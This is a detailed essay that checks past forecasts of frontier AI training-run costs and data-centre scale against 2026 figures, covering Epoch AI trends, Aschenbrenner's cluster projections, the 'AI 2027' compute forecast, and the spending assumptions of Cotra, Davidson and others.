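Many forecasters expected little growth at all, for reasons that were sensible at the time. One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. Forecasters had also seen an earlier extrapolation greatly overshoot. In 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that compute for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. One team calculated that on this trend the largest experiment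 of 2021 should have cost $0.2–1.5 billion, but it put the cost of GPT-3 at only $4.6 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions with known outcomes. Individual forecasters did no better on these than an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is some support for extrapolating trends, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where a simple rule does well. Forecasters also underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

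### How far the date can move

The table below repeats the 2024 calculation with other inputs.

| Starting point | Yearly growth | $1 billion reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at $40 million, March 2023 | 2.4 | November 2026 |
| The same | 2.0 | November 2027 |
| The same | 2.9 | March 2026 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 3.0 | February 2026 |
| GPT-4 at $40 million, August 2022 | 2.4 | April 2026 |
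| GPT-4 at $12 million, March 2023 | 2.4 | April 2028 |
| GPT-4 at $160 million, March 2023 | 2.4 | April 2025 |
| GPT-4 at $79 million (rental), March 2023 | 2.5 | December 2025 |
| Grok 4 at $490 million, July 2025 | 2.4 | May 2026 |

The cost of GPT-4 is the largest source of uncertainty. Its 90% range of $12–160 million moves the projected date by three years, while the interval around the growth rate moves it by 20 months. Scharre put more emphasis on the growth rate, because an error in it compounds while an error in the starting cost stays the same size. That reasoning holds for his projections, which run to 2042, but an error in the growth rate has little time to compound over less than four years.

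The forecast also depends on the date assigned to the starting cost. Cottier and colleagues used GPT-4's release date. Using the end of its training, seven months earlier, moves the predicted date of the billion-dollar run seven months earlier too. The forecast is then of when a company will finish such a run, which the public may not learn until much later.

Google does not sell its TPU chips, so the researchers estimated that each one costs the company about $5,000. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs reduces the sample to 22 and raises growth to 3.0-fold a year. Growth was similar when the researchers used the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten, and when they changed how fast chips lose value. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, covered 45 models and reported the same 2.4-fold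 annual growth. But *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reported growth equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, which would put the first billion-dollar run in April 2026.

GPT-4 was also an unusual starting point. According to Scharre, it used about ten times as much compute as the trend for large models implied, so a projection from it assumes that some later model will exceed the trend by as much. If GPT-4 also cost ten times as much as a typical large model, a typical one would not reach $1 billion until mid-2029.

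General inflation over this period has little effect on the date when a training run's cost reaches $1 billion. Epoch AI converted the estimates to 2023 dollars with the American consumer price index, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), which republishes them. If prices rise 3% a year, the cost in current dollars passes $1 billion about six weeks before the cost in 2023 dollars does. Chip rental prices can move the date much more. The rise in H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 would bring forward the date of a billion-dollar rental cost by about four months, with no increase in computation.

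### What the line could not show

The data behind the estimate that costs grew 2.4x per year end in December 2023, before reinforcement learning gave companies a way to improve models without larger pretraining runs. After that, a company could increase its total spending without increasing the cost of its largest run. A trend fitted to the costs of final runs can't predict whether companies will do this.

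The estimated growth rate is still cited, although the conditions behind it have changed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on whether smaller countries can afford their own frontier models, cite Cottier and colleagues' estimate that costs grow two to three and a half times a year. If Grok 4 is still the most expensive run in December 2026, the record cost has grown 1.96-fold a year since GPT-4, slightly below the bottom of the 2024 interval, with all of that growth occurring before August 2025.

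Only a few companies can now afford to break the record, so the date also depends on their individual decisions. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, which by itself ruled out a billion-dollar model from that run before 2027.

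## Scenarios of trillion-dollar clusters

Trend lines fitted to past runs put the first billion-dollar run in 2026 or 2027. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead extrapolated the growth in the size of training clusters. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that a single cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by about 2030.

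Unlike most forecasters, he said which cost he meant, the capital cost of the cluster. He thought it was a mistake to quote $100 million for GPT-4, roughly the price of renting the chips for three months. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, he argued, and a developer also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. A three-month run on one of his clusters would cost about an eighteenth of the capital cost, or some $56 billion for the trillion-dollar cluster.

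### Ten times more every two years

| Year | Chips, in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | a small or medium US state |
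| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner derived the whole table from one growth rate. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, or tenfold every two years. He extended that rate from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

He estimated the cost of that first cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years would cost $440–660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, which he doubled because chips make up about half the cost of a cluster. Cottier and colleagues' later estimate is higher, but its range includes $500 million.

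At constant prices, ten thousand times as much computing would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that the computing a dollar buys would increase by about 35% a year, which over eight years brings the cost down to $450 billion. He also expected construction to become more expensive, because developers would have to pay for new power plants up front. He allowed one kilowatt of power per H100 equivalent throughout. If chips became more efficient, he expected companies to use the same electricity for more computing.

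He called all of these numbers rough and thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough to build artificial general intelligence.

### Who would pay for it

Aschenbrenner expected the world's total investment in AI to double every year, more slowly than the largest cluster would grow. It would rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, pass $1 trillion in 2027, and reach $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By 2030, AI would need as much electricity as the United States produced in 2024, and four times the 2024 capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, for its most advanced chips.

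AI revenue would have to grow fast enough to justify spending on this scale. Reports put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. Extending that trend, Aschenbrenner expected $10 billion by early 2025, and thought that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. For example, he calculated that an AI add-on for Microsoft Office would bring in $140 billion a year if a third of Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for it.

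Aschenbrenner argued that each tenfold increase in investment would produce a better model, which would earn enough to justify the last cluster and persuade investors to pay for one ten times bigger. GPT-4's cluster had cost $500 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI were soon earning billions a year. He expected spending to run ahead of revenue, because companies order chips long before they have a product to sell. His case for the largest clusters depended on AI that could do office work, since the world pays tens of trillions of dollars a year in white-collar wages.

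Fortune (2026) reports that he runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's ideas, with large bets on power generation.

### The gigawatt sites of 2026

The 2024 row came true within months. xAI's Colossus 1, in Memphis, had 100,000 H100s by September of that year, according to Epoch AI.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 required a cluster with the equivalent of a million H100s, drawing a gigawatt and costing tens of billions of dollars. The table shows the five largest sites in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, along with Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. IT power is the electricity used by the computing hardware alone, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

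| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100 equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | $26 billion |
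| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 446,000 | 369 MW | $14 billion |

The cost estimates depend on the power estimates, so an error in power carries over into cost. Epoch AI's published figures for *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* all work out to about $38 million per megawatt, and the same rate gives the costs of Colossus 2, Prometheus and Atlanta in the table.

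Colossus 2 meets all three conditions. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) began clearing land for it in February 2025. By mid-June 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and had cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Aschenbrenner's growth rate implies a million H100 equivalents in August 2026, so his forecast was off by about two months. New Carlisle has a gigawatt of power but not yet a million H100 equivalents. Abilene has reached a million on somewhat less than a gigawatt, because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt than New Carlisle's Amazon chips.

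The estimates could be wrong by enough to change how the sites rank. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an 80% chance that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

Aschenbrenner also got the growth rate right. He forecast tenfold growth every two years, or a doubling every 7.2 months, and Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power has grown more slowly, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the record at a single site at ten months. Chips have become more efficient, and companies have not used all of the gain to build bigger sites.

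### One run or many jobs

This does not show that anyone has carried out a gigawatt training run. Three companies share Colossus 2: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. New Carlisle and Abilene each serve one developer, but a developer can divide a site among pretraining, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI warns readers of its ranking that a single run may not use a whole data centre.

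Microsoft has described its Fairwater sites both as running a single job and as running several kinds of work. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, one of its managers, says the network is running "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". The same article says that training is no longer a single job, since it now covers pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the company can move these kinds of work between sites to keep its chips busy. That flexibility would be of little use if one pretraining run filled the whole network for months.

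Pretraining is the hardest of these jobs to spread across sites. Each chip works on its own slice of the text, then shares its results with all the others so they can update the model together. If one link is slow, the other chips wait. Microsoft has laid dedicated fibre between its sites for this reason. Its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites together have just over a gigawatt of IT power and 1.2 million H100 equivalents, enough for Aschenbrenner's 2026 row if the two can work as a single cluster. Aschenbrenner named distributed training as a key uncertainty because a hundred smaller electricity supplies are much easier to find than one enormous one.

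Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that delays in communication and mismatched chips made it hard for SpaceX to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rent would cover the cost of the site in about ten months, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that cost at $12.9 billion. The rent comes to about $6.20 an hour for each of the site's 276,000 H100 equivalents, three times the usual $2. (Anthropic also began using Colossus 2 in June 2026, so the hourly price is lower if the rent covers part of that site too.) A three-month run on all of Colossus 1 would yield about 9 × 10^26 FLOP and cost Anthropic $3.75 billion in rent, while the same run would use up about $700 million of the site's value for an owner. Anthropic could pass $1 billion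 in rental cost with a run of ordinary size for 2026, but nobody has reported that it trains a single large model there.

Company statements about the sites call for the same caution as statements about runs. In June 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Fairwater Wisconsin the home of the world's most powerful supercomputer, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the site had 446,000 H100 equivalents, well under half its estimate for Colossus 2 that month. It estimates the site's cost at $14 billion, more than four times the $3.3 billion Microsoft announced in 2024, perhaps because the announced sum left out most of the chips.

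### Spending ahead of the forecast, revenue behind it

The four largest American spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft) spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), which expected $600–700 billion for 2026. By October 2026, Fortune reported that their plans had grown to as much as $740 billion, with about $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta.

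Aschenbrenner forecast $500 billion of AI spending worldwide in 2026. The four companies' total also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but they would match his figure by themselves if just over two thirds of their spending went to AI. Spending by Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies would add to that, so the forecast was about right, and if anything too low. To reach $1 trillion in 2027, the four would have to raise their spending by another 35%, after increases of 84% in 2025 and up to 79% in 2026. Investors have begun to doubt that companies can keep financing this spending.

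AI revenue has come in below Aschenbrenner's forecast that a single big technology company would reach $100 billion by the middle of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was 58% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about $68 billion a year. Neither company has reached the forecast level, though Google's and Microsoft's AI sales are harder to separate from the rest of their business.

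The revenue trend held up quite well. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in February 2024 to $50 billion in November 2026, doubling about every seven months, compared with Aschenbrenner's six. His date for reaching $100 billion was also early by his own arithmetic, since doubling every six months from $2 billion reaches $100 billion only in December 2026. The gigawatt clusters were still built on schedule because investors paid for them before the revenue arrived.

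### The rows for 2028 and 2030

The next row's forecast of ten gigawatts at one site in 2028 looks out of reach. The largest site that Epoch AI expects to be finished that year is Fairwater Wisconsin, which it projects will have 2,263 megawatts and 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the second quarter, at a cost of $85.7 billion. That is less than a quarter of the forecast's power and just under half its computing power.

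Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, but construction would have to start soon. Colossus 2 went from bare land to 946 megawatts in 16 months, and nobody has built faster on that scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the essay's claims against later events, reports that Meta plans to expand its Hyperion site in Louisiana to 7.5 gigawatts and has ordered ten gas plants for it. Epoch AI projects 1.632 gigawatts for Hyperion in 2028.

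Whole companies may reach ten gigawatts sooner. SpaceX has raised its plans for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts across many sites, and Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November 2026. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both 2027 totals are company-wide, so they would fulfil Aschenbrenner's forecast of a training cluster only if the company could connect its sites well enough to train one model on them.

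*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, use 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion for the hardware. Aschenbrenner's cluster is five times as expensive and needs eleven times the power. If the record for power keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts, it will reach 9 gigawatts in spring 2029 and 100 gigawatts in early 2032. The leading machine in 2030 may therefore fall between the two forecasts, although the sites now under construction fall short even of the ten-month trend.

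Aschenbrenner's price for 2030 also looks too low for that much power. A trillion dollars for 100 gigawatts is $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $38 billion at 2026 sites. He assumed that the cost of each unit of computing would fall while its power use stayed constant, which lowers the cost per gigawatt. In practice both have fallen, so a gigawatt has stayed expensive. At the 2026 price, $1 trillion would buy about 26 gigawatts.

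He was more accurate about the source of the electricity. He argued that natural gas was the fastest way to power large clusters in the United States, and xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to get Colossus 2 running quickly. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will have their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI.

### Two proposals from early 2024

Aschenbrenner supported his figures with press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate for 2028, and that Sam Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chips and data centres. He noted that many people had laughed at the $7 trillion figure, but thought it less absurd once one did the sums.

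The name Stargate outlived the original plan and now refers to OpenAI's $500 billion multi-site construction programme with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counts seven sites in the United States, with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* describes OpenAI as building sites under the Stargate name outside the joint venture with SoftBank. Abilene, the most advanced site, cost about $31 billion. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, not OpenAI, as the owner and user of an expansion there.

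Microsoft is building a data centre, Fairwater Wisconsin, that is close to the computer described in the leaked 2024 report. It will probably serve OpenAI and should cost $85.7 billion by 2028. Epoch AI had earlier projected more than $100 billion in the introduction to its data-centre hub. The leaked report therefore forecast the price of a site fairly well, four years in advance. A three-month training run using the whole site would cost about $4.8 billion.

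Nothing on the scale of Altman's $7 trillion has followed, and Stargate's $500 billion is one fourteenth of it. The sum makes more sense as a forecast for the whole industry. Quartz cites a McKinsey estimate that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by 2030, and Aschenbrenner's investment figures add up to about $8 trillion by the end of 2029.

### The training runs in "AI 2027"

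"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, gives sizes for individual training runs. In the scenario, models built by a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, take over AI research in 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much computing power the company would have and how it would use it.

Romeo Dean started with the world's stock of AI chips, which he expected to grow 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied it by the leading company's share, which rises from about 5% in 2024 to nearly 20% in 2027, and by the fraction of its chips that the company uses for training. For the model Agent-1, OpenBrain has 9% of the world's 18 million H100 equivalents and uses 40% of its share, or about 650,000, for training. These chips perform roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP from July 2025 to February 2026 at 30% utilisation.

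Dean did not price the runs. The last column applies the ratio of dollars to FLOP in his forecast of the company's computing budget.

| Model | Training period | Training compute | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | $1.3–2.2 billion |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | about $5 billion |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | about $15 billion |
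| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | a further 10^28 FLOP | about $10 billion |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | a further 10^28 FLOP | about $10 billion |

These are among the most aggressive forecasts of run size from any source, and no known run comes near them. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative quoted an estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, then the largest known model. That is half of Agent-0's training compute and an eighth of Agent-1's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of Agent-1's compute. Even Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next run is less than a tenth of Agent-2's compute, and OpenBrain would have almost finished Agent-2 by the time that run starts.

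The rest of the forecast was much better:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | about 20 million |
| Leading company's chips, 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million |
| Its computing costs, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | about $17 billion at OpenAI |
| Its computing costs, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned at OpenAI |
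| Its annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion at OpenAI, about $68 billion at Anthropic |
| Its power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI expects slightly more |

OpenAI's chip figures come from Epoch AI, and the figures for OpenAI's spending come from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Dean's computing costs are ranges because two tables in his forecast differ slightly.

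Dean said in advance that his estimates of chip production and of each company's share were uncertain but informed, while his division of a company's computing among different uses was "a best guess not an informed forecast". The run sizes depend on that guess, which was the part of the forecast that failed. Dean assumed that 40% of the company's chips would be training one model at a time, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning together. If research took half of the company's chips and final runs took a tenth of those chips, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Agent-1 would get 5% of the company's chips and its training run would shrink to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's.

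In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for a time, and a secret training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP is now physically possible. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete one in less than three months and Abilene in less than four, though neither site was big enough when the scenario had Agent-1 in training. Construction has kept close enough to the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 that hardware no longer rules out a run costing several billion dollars. Whether a company does one depends on what else it could do with the chips. SpaceXAI, for example, has chosen to let two other companies use part of Colossus 2.

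## Spending assumptions in models of when advanced AI will arrive

Some forecasters have predicted the cost of the largest training run only because they needed the figure to answer another question: when AI will be able to transform the economy. Their models start by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. They then ask when a developer will be able and willing to pay for it:

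affordable FLOP = dollars spent on one run × FLOP per dollar

The amount of compute a developer can afford grows as companies spend more and chips improve. Better algorithms lower the amount required, since a developer can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. The model's date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required one. To simplify the calculation, forecasters often combine FLOP and the quality of algorithms in one measure called effective compute.

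### Cotra's billion-dollar run in 2025

The best-known of these models is Ajeya Cotra's "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors", which she wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such an AI from the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, the computation of all evolution, and the information in the genome. Her best guess was a 46% chance that this compute would be affordable by 2050.

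Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run in 2020 cost $2–8 million. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending would have to double about every six months, which she thought consistent with recent growth and with the resources of a company like Google. She expected several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run for promising research results alone, before AI earned them much. Her conservative alternative for 2025 was $300 million.

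For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company could afford in 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash. She thought such a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a chance at transformative AI, which would let it spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project. A whole project costs perhaps two to ten times as much as the computing for its final training run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

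Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in the text, but her best-guess spreadsheet uses 2.5, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. At that slower rate, the largest run in 2040 would cost $64 billion.

Cotra capped the cost of one run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based the cap on two American projects: the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once a run reaches the cap, its cost grows with the economy, at 3% a year. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, that happens in about 2047. (Ben Cottier took the threshold for his 2023 projection from this cap.)

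### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. After a sharp fall in technology shares, however, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than before.

She raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar instead, for reasons that Hadshar lists. The chip in her original calculation, Nvidia's V100, was already being replaced by one that did two to three times as much computing per dollar. Big companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these corrections multiply the computing a dollar buys by 6 to 13, and her new figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

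That was too optimistic. An H100 rented at $2 an hour performs about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and the owner of the one-gigawatt site described earlier gets about 1.8 × 10^18. Undoing the corrections gives an original estimate of roughly 3–6 × 10^17, which is closer to the rental figure.

In the 2020 version of Cotra's model, $1 billion would buy about 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The largest known runs of that year, Grok 3 and Grok 4, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's forecast of the largest run was almost exactly right because she overestimated spending by about as much as she underestimated FLOP per dollar. With the 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar, $1 billion would have bought eight to eleven times as much compute as those runs used.

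### Davidson's share of the world's chips

Davidson's 2023 report, also from Open Philanthropy, keeps Cotra's way of estimating the requirement and adds the effect of AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy to AI that could do all of it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his median forecast is that it takes three years.

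Growth that fast depends on a surge in spending. Davidson divided the cost of the largest run into two factors:

cost of largest run = world spending on computing × share used by one run

Davidson expected the largest run to cost about $4 billion in 2030, in line with Cotra's path, up from about $10 million for Google's 2022 model PaLM. He expected governments and companies to eventually "wake up" to the prospect of AI adding tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. The cost of the largest run would then grow about 2.6-fold a year, mostly because developers would devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. Davidson put the realistic maximum for one run at a tenth of the computing that the world's chips could do in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. Once runs reached that limit, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, at about 25% a year.

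He based the 25% on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. He described his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Davidson's model lets total spending on computing rise to 10% of world output. A training run that used a tenth of that would cost 1% of world output, while Cotra's cap is equivalent to about 0.25%. Davidson defended a high ceiling by arguing that earlier AI will already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone trains advanced AI.

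So far, total spending has grown faster than Davidson expected, and the share going to any single training run has stayed small. He would have been surprised if the supply of chips grew by more than about 50% a year, even after the wake-up. The four largest American spenders raised their capital investment by 84% in 2025. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he was counting chips of constant quality and because factories can switch from making other chips to making AI chips.

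Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 0.14% of what the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. A run at Davidson's maximum would have occupied 2 million H100s for a full year, more than OpenAI's entire stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while no run since July 2025 has a higher published cost than Grok 4. Published figures therefore suggest that the largest run's share of the world's AI compute has been falling.

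### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, estimates the training requirement in the same way as Cotra and Davidson but calculates how much the world should invest instead of assuming what companies are willing to spend. The calculation weighs what people give up now against what AI will produce later. For 2025 it gave $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. The four big American companies spent $413 billion on capital investment that year, one sixtieth as much, and not all of it went to AI.

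Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* treats the gap as a sign that the world could be investing far too little. It concedes that no single model can capture every bottleneck, but warns that adding bottlenecks to make the results less extreme may amount to forcing the model to produce a desired answer. That is a fair point about method, but GATE still has little value as a forecast of spending, since companies cannot raise or use sixty times as much money just because a model shows that the investment would pay off. The $25 trillion also covers all investment in AI, so it cannot be compared with the cost of a single training run.

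The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets no limit on what a company would pay for one training run. It takes the growth of a leading developer's computing power as an input and divides that power among training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. It estimates how much effective compute is needed from the length of the software tasks that models can complete, whereas Cotra based the estimate on the brain. A model of this kind can be right about a company's total computing power and still be wrong about a single training run, as Dean's forecast for "AI 2027" was.

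### The assumed paths and the record

The table compares the assumptions with the central estimates given earlier. Cotra's figures for 2020 and 2021 are her minimum predictions for the end of each year, and her figures for 2022 to 2024 assume steady growth from there to $1 billion. Davidson's figures assume steady growth from PaLM to 2030. The last column shows OpenAI's estimated research compute, taken as half of its total compute spending in 2025 and 2026.

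| Year | Cotra | Davidson | Most expensive known run | OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | | $5 million (GPT-3) | |
| 2021 | $80 million | | about $10 million | |
| 2022 | $150 million | $10 million | $79 million (GPT-4) | |
| 2023 | $280 million | $21 million | $192 million (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | |
| 2024 | $530 million | $45 million | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $5 billion |
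| 2025 | $1 billion | $95 million | $490 million (Grok 4) | $8.5 billion |
| 2026 | $1.3 billion | $200 million | no higher estimate | $25 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion | $4 billion | | |

Cotra's early predictions were far off. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but the first to come close was GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. From 2022 to 2025, her projected spending was at most about twice the actual figure before adjusting for inflation. Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so in constant dollars her 2025 projection was about 2.5 times the actual figure, and her conservative projection of $300 million was closer than her main one. She also expected the most expensive run to belong to an unreleased model, so she may have been closer than the table indicates if a company has trained such a model in secret.

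Amodei's forecasts for 2025 were at least four times too high if read as the cost of a training run. Cotra's forecast, which she based on company resources, was closer, although she made it three to four years earlier and had only public information, while Amodei had inside knowledge.

Davidson gave only a starting point and an endpoint of $4 billion. A path of steady growth between them was five to nine times too low between 2022 and 2025. He had started from the largest publicly known run in July 2022, when OpenAI was weeks from finishing GPT-4. If no larger run appears, the path will catch up with Grok 4's cost in 2027 or 2028. Because he didn't specify the path, the shortfall is less a measure of his forecast than of how fast costs rose in its first years.

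Both spending paths look far too low when compared with a company's whole research budget. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, more than Cotra or Davidson expected a single run to cost in 2030. On Cotra's path, the cost of a run would reach OpenAI's estimated 2026 spending on research compute in about 2036.

Cotra underestimated how quickly companies would find the money and overestimated how much of it they would put into one run. She thought the computing for a final run would be between a tenth and a half of a project's cost. If OpenAI had put a share in the middle of that range into one final run, its 2024 research compute spending would have included a billion-dollar run a year before her date. But Denain and Wu found that all of OpenAI's final runs together took just under a tenth of that spending. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget covers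 several projects.

Reviewers have sometimes confused the cost of a single training run with total spending on chips and data centres. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close on willingness to spend", which it defines as the money companies put into chips and data centres, and that they more or less predicted the data-centre boom. Cotra's $1 billion was the cost of the computing for one run, while the boom costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The essay is right that her number was close, but the evidence for that is Grok 4's training cost, not data-centre construction.

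### How far a wrong figure moves the date

Even a large error in assumed spending moves the date of affordability by only a few years. In Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet, as Davidson describes it, spending on the largest run and FLOP per dollar each double every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three. Taking 2.5 years for all three, effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so:

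shift in years = log10(change in spending) ÷ 0.36

Suppose that transformative AI takes 100,000 times as much effective compute as $1 billion would buy in 2025. That is an increase of five orders of magnitude, which would take just under 14 years, until late 2038, if effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

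| Assumption changed | Transformative AI affordable |
|---|---|
| None ($1 billion in 2025) | late 2038 |
| $10 billion in 2025 | early 2036 |
| $100 million in 2025 | mid-2041 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | early 2043 |
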